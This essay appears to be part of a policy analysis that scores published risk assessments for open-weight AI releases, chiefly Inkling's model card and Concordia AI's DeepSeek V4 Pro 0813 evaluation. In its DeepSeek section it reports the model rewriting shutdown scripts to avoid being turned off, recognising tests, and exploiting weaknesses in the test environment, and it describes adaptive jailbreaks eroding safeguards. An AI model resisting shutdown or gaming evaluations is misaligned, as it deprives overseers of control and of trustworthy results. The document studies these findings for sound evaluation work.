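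Under the guide, this assessment might score 2 each for AI baseline, uncertainty and withholding condition, 1 for threat model, and 0 for non-AI baseline. Those scores are enough for this model, because the comparison shows that the model adds little to what people can already download. The test is also practical, since ruling out a 5-point rise takes about 300 tasks if the two versions differ on 12% of them.

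Tse and colleagues also favour adjusting the effort to the model, but they measure its capability against the best closed models. They recommend the most intensive evaluation for releases that exceed those models, standard protocols for releases that match them, and lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation, for releases well below them. This leaves a gap, because a model well below the best closed models can still be a large advance on anything people can already run unmonitored. A better rule is to require full analysis when a release beats existing open-weight models in any dangerous domain or makes the same capability much cheaper.

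Under that rule, the company's size wouldn't matter. A small developer with an unusually strong model would need a full assessment, but could reduce the cost by relying on shared trials or asking a government institute to run the tests. McCaslin and colleagues similarly allow developers of weaker models to compare them with a higher-scoring frontier model instead of with human experts. But they warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which the comparison models keep getting stronger, making it harder to see how capable the weaker ones have become. A short document should therefore give the model's actual scores as well as the difference from the comparison model.

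### Writing to the guide, and writing at length

Once developers know how raters score, they will write to score well, which is partly the purpose of a scoring guide. If a company tunes its rival's model properly to earn a 3, readers get a better comparison, and the motive doesn't matter much. It becomes a problem when a developer can earn the same score by imitating the language of a good assessment.

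McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent boilerplate answers by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. A developer can answer "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with almost anything, but has to be specific when asked what experience the test's writers have in the field. Raters can also repeat a few of the reported tests once the weights are public. If they can't reproduce the results, the score for that criterion should drop to 1.

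Repeating a developer's tests won't reveal what it chose not to test. A company could write an excellent threat model for phishing even though its model is better at building attacks. Raters therefore need to check which domains the developer chose before they score the analysis, and ask for a reason for each omission.

Research quoted in *Generic Risk Factors* (2018), a post on a corporate law site, found that US courts and regulators were less likely to find fault with longer and more generic risk disclosures. Companies therefore had a reason to keep padding their disclosures, even though generic text was less useful to analysts. AI developers would have the same incentive if raters gave them credit for every risk they mentioned.

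The simplest way to separate analysis from boilerplate is to score the evidence for each conclusion and give no credit for additional text. One page with a fair comparison and a dated condition for withholding the weights should score higher than sixty pages of background. Raters could also record the share of a document's conclusions that they could trace to evidence, which would fall if a developer added ten unsupported conclusions. A document that is long because the developer tested many things should not be penalized, since its conclusions should be traceable.

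### Details too dangerous to publish

A developer may have good reason to withhold some evidence. A biology test that names a pathogen and the step where novices fail could help an attacker, and so could a full account of how the evaluators removed the model's safeguards. Raters who treated every omission as a failure would push developers to publish information they shouldn't, but accepting every appeal to security would let developers use "we cannot share details" as boilerplate.

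McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer may leave out hazardous details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. A useful statement would specify what the party saw, how long it had, and whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. Under the scoring guide, such a statement could justify a 3, because readers can confirm it with the organisation that made it. A developer that says it shared the details but doesn't name the recipient should get a 1 for the claims that depend on those details.

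The independence of external evaluators also matters. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to each one. A statement from a firm that gets most of its income from the developer is weaker evidence than one from a public institute, and the assessment should disclose the relationship.

Most of what a rater needs, such as the number of questions, the models compared, the tuning time and the uncertainty interval for the difference, would give an attacker almost no help. Developers can usually publish even a sample question with the pathogen and the procedure blacked out, as OpenAI has done, and readers can still judge whether the test asks for textbook facts or practical advice.

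## How published assessments score

Two reviews, published about two years apart, found that complete analyses of open-weight risk were rare. Neither used the five criteria in the scoring guide, so they give only a rough idea of how release documents would score. Two assessments from 2026 can be examined more closely, Thinking Machines' case for releasing its model Inkling and an outside evaluation that DeepSeek paid for.

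### Two reviews of earlier work

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues graded seven studies against their six steps. Each study covered a different misuse, including targeted phishing and child sexual abuse material. The study on voice-cloning scams dated from 2019 and the others from 2023. For each step, the graders recorded whether the study addressed it clearly, partly or not at all. They found the risk analysis incomplete in six of the seven studies.

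Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the six studies couldn't show by themselves that open-weight models had increased the risk, though they didn't conclude that the studies were wrong. The biology study, for example, found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues also thought the gaps helped explain why the debate had become so heated, since researchers who examined different steps under different assumptions could reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other's findings.

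Most of those studies warned about open models, whereas developers usually argue in their release documents that the model is safe to publish. Without a baseline, neither kind of document can show whether a release adds risk.

The second review, written for RAND by Paskov and colleagues in May 2026, examined how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. They argue that most evaluation practices were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights, so they propose four criteria for evaluations that suit open weights. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

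This is the best evidence so far that weak evaluation is normal among open-weight releases, but it isn't a count of marginal-risk assessments. An evaluation can suit open weights well, for instance by testing a copy of the model with its refusals removed, without comparing the model to those people can already download. The count also weights minor and leading model families equally. Few releases raise the open-weight baseline, so the documents for the strongest models matter most, and a developer of one of these models may have done much better or worse than the typical family.

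The review period includes OpenAI's gpt-oss but ended before Inkling and DeepSeek's August model came out.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines, the company led by Mira Murati, released Inkling on July 15, 2026. The model accepts text, images and audio and replies in text. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company was focusing on letting customers adapt the model rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. The company sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker, for this purpose.

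Thinking Machines explained its decision sixteen days later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which argues almost entirely from marginal risk. Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the main question was whether releasing its weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company accepted that a model could add risk without being the most capable, so it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its adaptability or its accessibility might make harmful capabilities easier to use. These are good questions that many assessments based on test scores leave out.

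Thinking Machines tested Inkling internally, gave four outside organisations early access to test it, and ran a fine-tuning study meant to show the worst the model could do. The internal tests covered dangerous knowledge and skills in weapons and hacking, a broad set of harmful requests, and harmful prompts in 17 languages paired with harmless lookalikes. Among the outside testers, Scale AI looked for breaches of Thinking Machines' rules for the model, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to elicit weapons-related and hacking skills, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

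The scores below are for the model card, which accompanied the weights. The later post helps explain the card, but readers deciding on July 15 whether to trust the release didn't have it.

#### Comparison with other models

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling with five open-weight models and three closed ones. The table gives three of its measures, in per cent. The first two columns come from FORTRESS, a safety test that measures how well a model resists harmful requests and how often it helps with harmless ones. The third is Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computer work.

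| Model | Weights | Resists harmful requests | Helps with harmless requests | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0 | 95.9 | 63.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6 | 90.5 | 56.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 54.1 | 98.3 | 51.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6 | 97.2 | 71.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 71.3 | 90.0 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0 | 98.5 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 65.2 | 98.0 | 73.8 |
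| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0 | 55.1 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4 | 98.1 | 89.5 |

Inkling resisted harmful requests better than any of the open-weight rivals, though its lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra is tiny. This result is useful to a company building a chatbot, but it has little to do with marginal risk from a determined attacker, who can fine-tune the refusals away.

The capability scores are more relevant. The card has 18 capability tests with a score for at least one open-weight rival, and at least one rival beat Inkling on each. GLM-5.2 has scores on 14 of these tests and beat Inkling on 12. If Inkling had been far better than its rivals at hacking or biology, it would probably have stood out on at least a few of the 18 tests.

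That is indirect support for the company's conclusion, and general benchmarks can hide large differences in dangerous skills, as CAISI found when it compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview. Thinking Machines did run the right kind of test, using versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do in biology, chemistry and hacking. But the card gives no scores from those tests, for Inkling or any other model. Because no published result directly supports the conclusion about dangerous capabilities, the AI baseline gets a 1.

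The card also has no open-weight comparison for audio. It gives Inkling's scores on three audio tests, but the only other model with scores is Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model that beat Inkling on all three. The company later said that audio was one of the features that might make harm easier.

Accessibility is easier to judge. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, more than GLM-5.3, and even its compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, far more than an ordinary laptop has. People can rent access from companies that host the model, but those companies can monitor how they use it. The card's hardware figures suggest that Inkling did not make dangerous capabilities much cheaper to run, although the card doesn't state this conclusion.

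#### The other four criteria

The card gets a 0 for its non-AI baseline. Thinking Machines assessed "knowledge and procedural uplift" but reported no comparison with web search, books or people working without AI. This matters because the company's conclusion is relative only to "the open-weight ecosystem".

The card gets a 1 for its threat model. It names areas of harm, including cyberattacks and weapons, but not who would cause the harm or what stops them now. The July 31 post adds that strong hacking models could reduce the time, money and skill an attack needs, and that attackers could use them against large numbers of unpatched systems. Both points apply to any capable hacking model and don't depend on anything the company found about Inkling.

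The card also gets a 0 for uncertainty. It gives most scores to a tenth of a percentage point without intervals. If the FORTRESS test of harmful requests had 500 independent questions, the 95% interval for Inkling's 0.4-point lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra would run from about −5 to +6 points. The card doesn't define "material", whereas Amazon's trial of attack planning at least set a minimum increase in advance. The company's confidence seems to have varied a little, since the card concludes that Inkling "did not present" a material risk, while the later post says such a risk is not likely.

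Thinking Machines does describe one weakness specifically. Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests presented as role-play or phrased indirectly, so in the model card Thinking Machines recommends that companies using the model add filters such as Llama Guard. This meets Kapoor and colleagues' request that developers state which safety measures they leave to others, but a criminal running the model privately would leave the filters out.

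The card gives no condition for withholding the model, so it scores 0 here as well. The July 31 post states that access should widen only when the evidence supports it, but doesn't specify what finding would fail that test. The post also appeared after Inkling's release, so it couldn't have bound the company in that decision.

#### A better order for the next model

The company has since put the principle into practice. On November 5, 2026, Thinking Machines made Inkling 2 Small available through Tinker but withheld the weights, which it planned to publish the following week, once outside safety testing was complete (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). According to Axios, the company had also planned to withhold the first Inkling-Small's weights until after testing.

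Testing before release is clearly better than testing afterwards, but naming the release week before the testers have finished suggests the company didn't expect to find a reason to stop. It may have had good grounds, perhaps from early results. Without a published limit, readers can't tell which result would have delayed the release of the weights.

The company also couldn't simply reuse its July conclusion. Inkling 2 Small ranked second on four of six coding tests in a comparison with GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3, although some models had no score on some tests. On a separate test of speeding up programs for AI chips, it solved an average of 54.25 of 69 tasks, ahead of GLM-5.3's 52.5 but behind Kimi K3.1 Pro's 60.5. GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model for hacking in Epoch AI's October figures. Speeding up programs is a different skill from attacking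 them, but a model this close to the best open-weight ones in coding needs its own cyber comparison, and the company can no longer expect a small difference just because its model isn't among the most capable.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813

DeepSeek had outsiders do the testing, which addresses one objection to self-assessment. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The scores here are based on the summary that Concordia AI published with the full report. The full report might deserve higher scores, especially for its threat model and treatment of uncertainty.

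#### Who paid, and who controlled the findings

DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, for a fee that the two companies agreed in advance and that didn't depend on the outcome. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that DeepSeek had agreed not to review, change or block the findings. That account comes from Concordia AI via the South China Morning Post, and DeepSeek didn't respond to the newspaper.

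These terms are good because a developer that can edit a report before publication can remove the worst result, and a fee tied to the outcome would give the evaluator a reason to leave it out. Several of the findings are unflattering, which suggests that Concordia AI reported freely.

Concordia AI has other relevant ties. It co-wrote the framework from which DeepSeek takes its red lines, and another with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 is one of the models in the comparison. Neither tie shows bias, but in a small field the same few organisations write the rules, advise the developers and test the models. The best protection is to publish enough detail for others to repeat the tests. In *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a post introducing its monitoring platform, Concordia AI similarly criticises developers' self-assessments for lacking standardisation and independent verification.

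#### Below which baseline?

Concordia AI compared V4 Pro 0813 with DeepSeek's April version, two open-weight rivals (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and one closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that V4 Pro 0813's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best open-weight and the best closed models in all five areas. The assessment gets a 2 because it reports a marginal-risk finding from one evaluator that tested named rivals. A strict rater could give it a 1 because the summary omits the rivals' scores.

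The assessment, however, compares V4 Pro 0813 with GLM-5.3, which nobody could download when DeepSeek released V4 Pro. According to it-daily's *New AI Model* (2026), that release was on August 13. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the next day and then held back its weights for two weeks. The assessment came out fifteen weeks after DeepSeek's release, so the comparison describes the risk V4 Pro added in November rather than when it was released.

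This would make no practical difference if Kimi K3, which was already available, also beat V4 Pro 0813 in every area. The summary doesn't specify which rival was ahead in which area. The question matters most for hacking, because it-daily reported at the time of the release that DeepSeek's model had mixed general benchmark results but was impressive at detecting security flaws. If only GLM-5.3 beat it at hacking, V4 Pro 0813 could have raised the open-weight baseline for about two weeks before GLM-5.3 overtook it.

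#### What testing through the API could measure

The evaluators tested the model as a "black box", sending requests through an API and reading the replies, so they couldn't inspect or retrain its weights. They tested it with and without DeepSeek's additional guardrails and used jailbreaks that adapted to its responses.

In the terms of the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, this covers ordinary users who have a jailbreak but not professional teams that fine-tune the model for attacks. OpenAI had trained copies of gpt-oss for biology and hacking because a determined attacker could do the same. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 was below its rivals, but it compared the models without such tuning, which might change the order.

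The comparison with and without guardrails is the most original part of the assessment. Under adaptive jailbreaks, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most in biology. Since the guardrails don't come with the weights, the 47.3 points roughly measure the protection that DeepSeek gives up in biology by publishing the weights instead of offering the model only through a guarded service.

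Few developers measure this, although comparing open and closed release requires it. Estimating harm would also require a threat model.

#### People, threats and doubts

In biology, Concordia AI found that the model beat human baselines on some tests and might reduce the knowledge needed to troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA and protein sequences. This earns a 2 for the non-AI baseline in biology. These findings only weakly support any claim about novices, given the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The summary includes no human comparison for cyberattacks, so that area gets a 0.

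The cyber finding is more specific than most. The model can help users find and exploit software flaws, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target alone. This shows which part of an attack the model helps with, but not which attackers couldn't already do that part. The threat model gets a 1, though a generous rater could give it a 2.

The summary gives no uncertainty intervals. In tests, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. If the 40% came from 50 independent cases, its 95% interval would run from about 26% to 54%. Readers need the number of cases to judge how reliable the 40% figure is.

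Concordia AI names the results it trusts least, which many evaluators don't do. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, especially in the tests of shutdown resistance and of misbehaviour when acting as an agent. It also tended to look up answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving problems normally, though few cases involved an exact shortcut. These warnings are based on what happened in this evaluation and identify the figures to doubt, so the mark is a 2. They would be more useful if Concordia AI had also said whether the figures were likely to be too high or too low. A model that behaves better when it notices a test would make 40% an underestimate, while one that treats the test as a game might make it an overestimate.

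#### Too late for the decision

The assessment scores 0 for its withholding condition because the weights were already public and no finding could have stopped their release. An outside evaluator can't decide whether a developer publishes its weights, but it can report to the developer before the decision, and the contract can specify what happens if the results are bad.

DeepSeek could have arranged the same tests earlier, because testing through an API doesn't require public weights. Thinking Machines gave its outside testers access to Inkling before release. Stan reports that Tencent also had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI test its Hy4 model before release.

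Even a late assessment can help companies already running the model add guardrails, give governments evidence about what people can download, and inform DeepSeek's decisions about its next model. Measured against November's baseline, V4 Pro 0813 would have been in the lowest tier of the policy DeepSeek published about a week later.

### The marks side by side

The marks in this table are our own judgments, using the scoring guide's scale from 0 to 3. No rating body has endorsed them. We included OpenAI's gpt-oss study because it is the most thorough published comparison of its kind.

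| Criterion | gpt-oss study | Inkling model card | Concordia AI's summary | Where a fair rater could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI baseline | 2 | 1 | 2 | Inkling could get 2 for its general benchmarks; the DeepSeek summary could get 1 because it omits the rivals' scores |
| Non-AI baseline | Biology 2, cyber 0 | 0 | Biology 2, cyber 0 | The DeepSeek summary could get 1 for biology because it doesn't identify the people behind the human baselines |
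| Threat model | 2 | 1 | 1 | The DeepSeek summary could get 2 for describing the help the model gives with attacks |
| Uncertainty | 2 | 0 | 2 | gpt-oss could get 3 for biology; the DeepSeek summary could get 1 because it has no intervals |
| Withholding condition | 1 | 0 | 0 | gpt-oss could get 2 because OpenAI had named its danger level before testing; Inkling could get 1 if the rater counts the later post |

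The gpt-oss study gets a 2 for its AI baseline because OpenAI tuned only its own model in biology and used no open-weight rival in cybersecurity. It also gets a 2 for its threat model because it describes an attacker's skills and budget but doesn't establish which step stops that attacker today. The case for a 3 on uncertainty is fairly strong in biology, since the study identified a statistically significant lead and acknowledged that its uneven tuning underestimated the rivals. Its withholding condition is weaker because OpenAI had a "High" danger level before the study began but never published the clear criteria METR had requested for reaching it.

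These documents differ in type, which affects their scores. A research paper has room for methods and uncertainty intervals that a model card doesn't, and a summary leaves out much of what its authors know. Scoring the card alone is still fair to readers, because they have to judge the release from what the developer publishes with it.

Some of the low marks would be easy to raise. Thinking Machines already had results for Inkling with refusals suppressed. Publishing them beside results for GLM-5.2, tested the same way, would have raised its AI baseline mark to at least a 2 without giving attackers any instructions. Concordia AI could have reported each rival's scores in its summary, along with the number of shutdown tests. The withholding condition takes no computing power, but it is the only item on the list that could force a company to give up a release, which is probably why all three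 documents score lowest on it.

### A good document and a safe model

These marks do not measure how dangerous a model is. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in detail and reached an alarming conclusion, although Anthropic competes with the model's developer. Inkling's card has low marks, but Inkling trailed at least one open-weight rival on every capability test where the card allows a comparison, so it may well have added almost nothing to the risk.

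A thin document is evidence of danger only if developers of dangerous models write thin documents more often than other developers do. Suppose that 10 of 100 releases substantially raise the risk. If 8 of those 10 have thin documents, and so do 72 of the other 90, then 10% of the releases with thin documents are dangerous, the same as the share among all releases. If developers with bad results tend to hide them, the figures might be 9 of 10 and 63 of 90, and the share would rise slightly, to 12.5%. The main problem with thin documents is that readers can't use them to find out which releases are dangerous.

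A good assessment can report a favourable result that doesn't answer the reader's question. The finding that V4 Pro 0813 had lower dangerous capabilities than the best open-weight models is only a comparison, and Concordia AI warns that lower capabilities don't necessarily mean lower risk once people use the model. Concordia AI's own tests found that the model could help people exploit software flaws and that its safeguards weakened badly under attack. According to Stan, FAR.AI had already called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

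A June report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese models should be judged by what they can do as well as by how far they trail the leading models. It concludes that Chinese systems could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. That conclusion is compatible with V4 Pro 0813 posing a small marginal risk.
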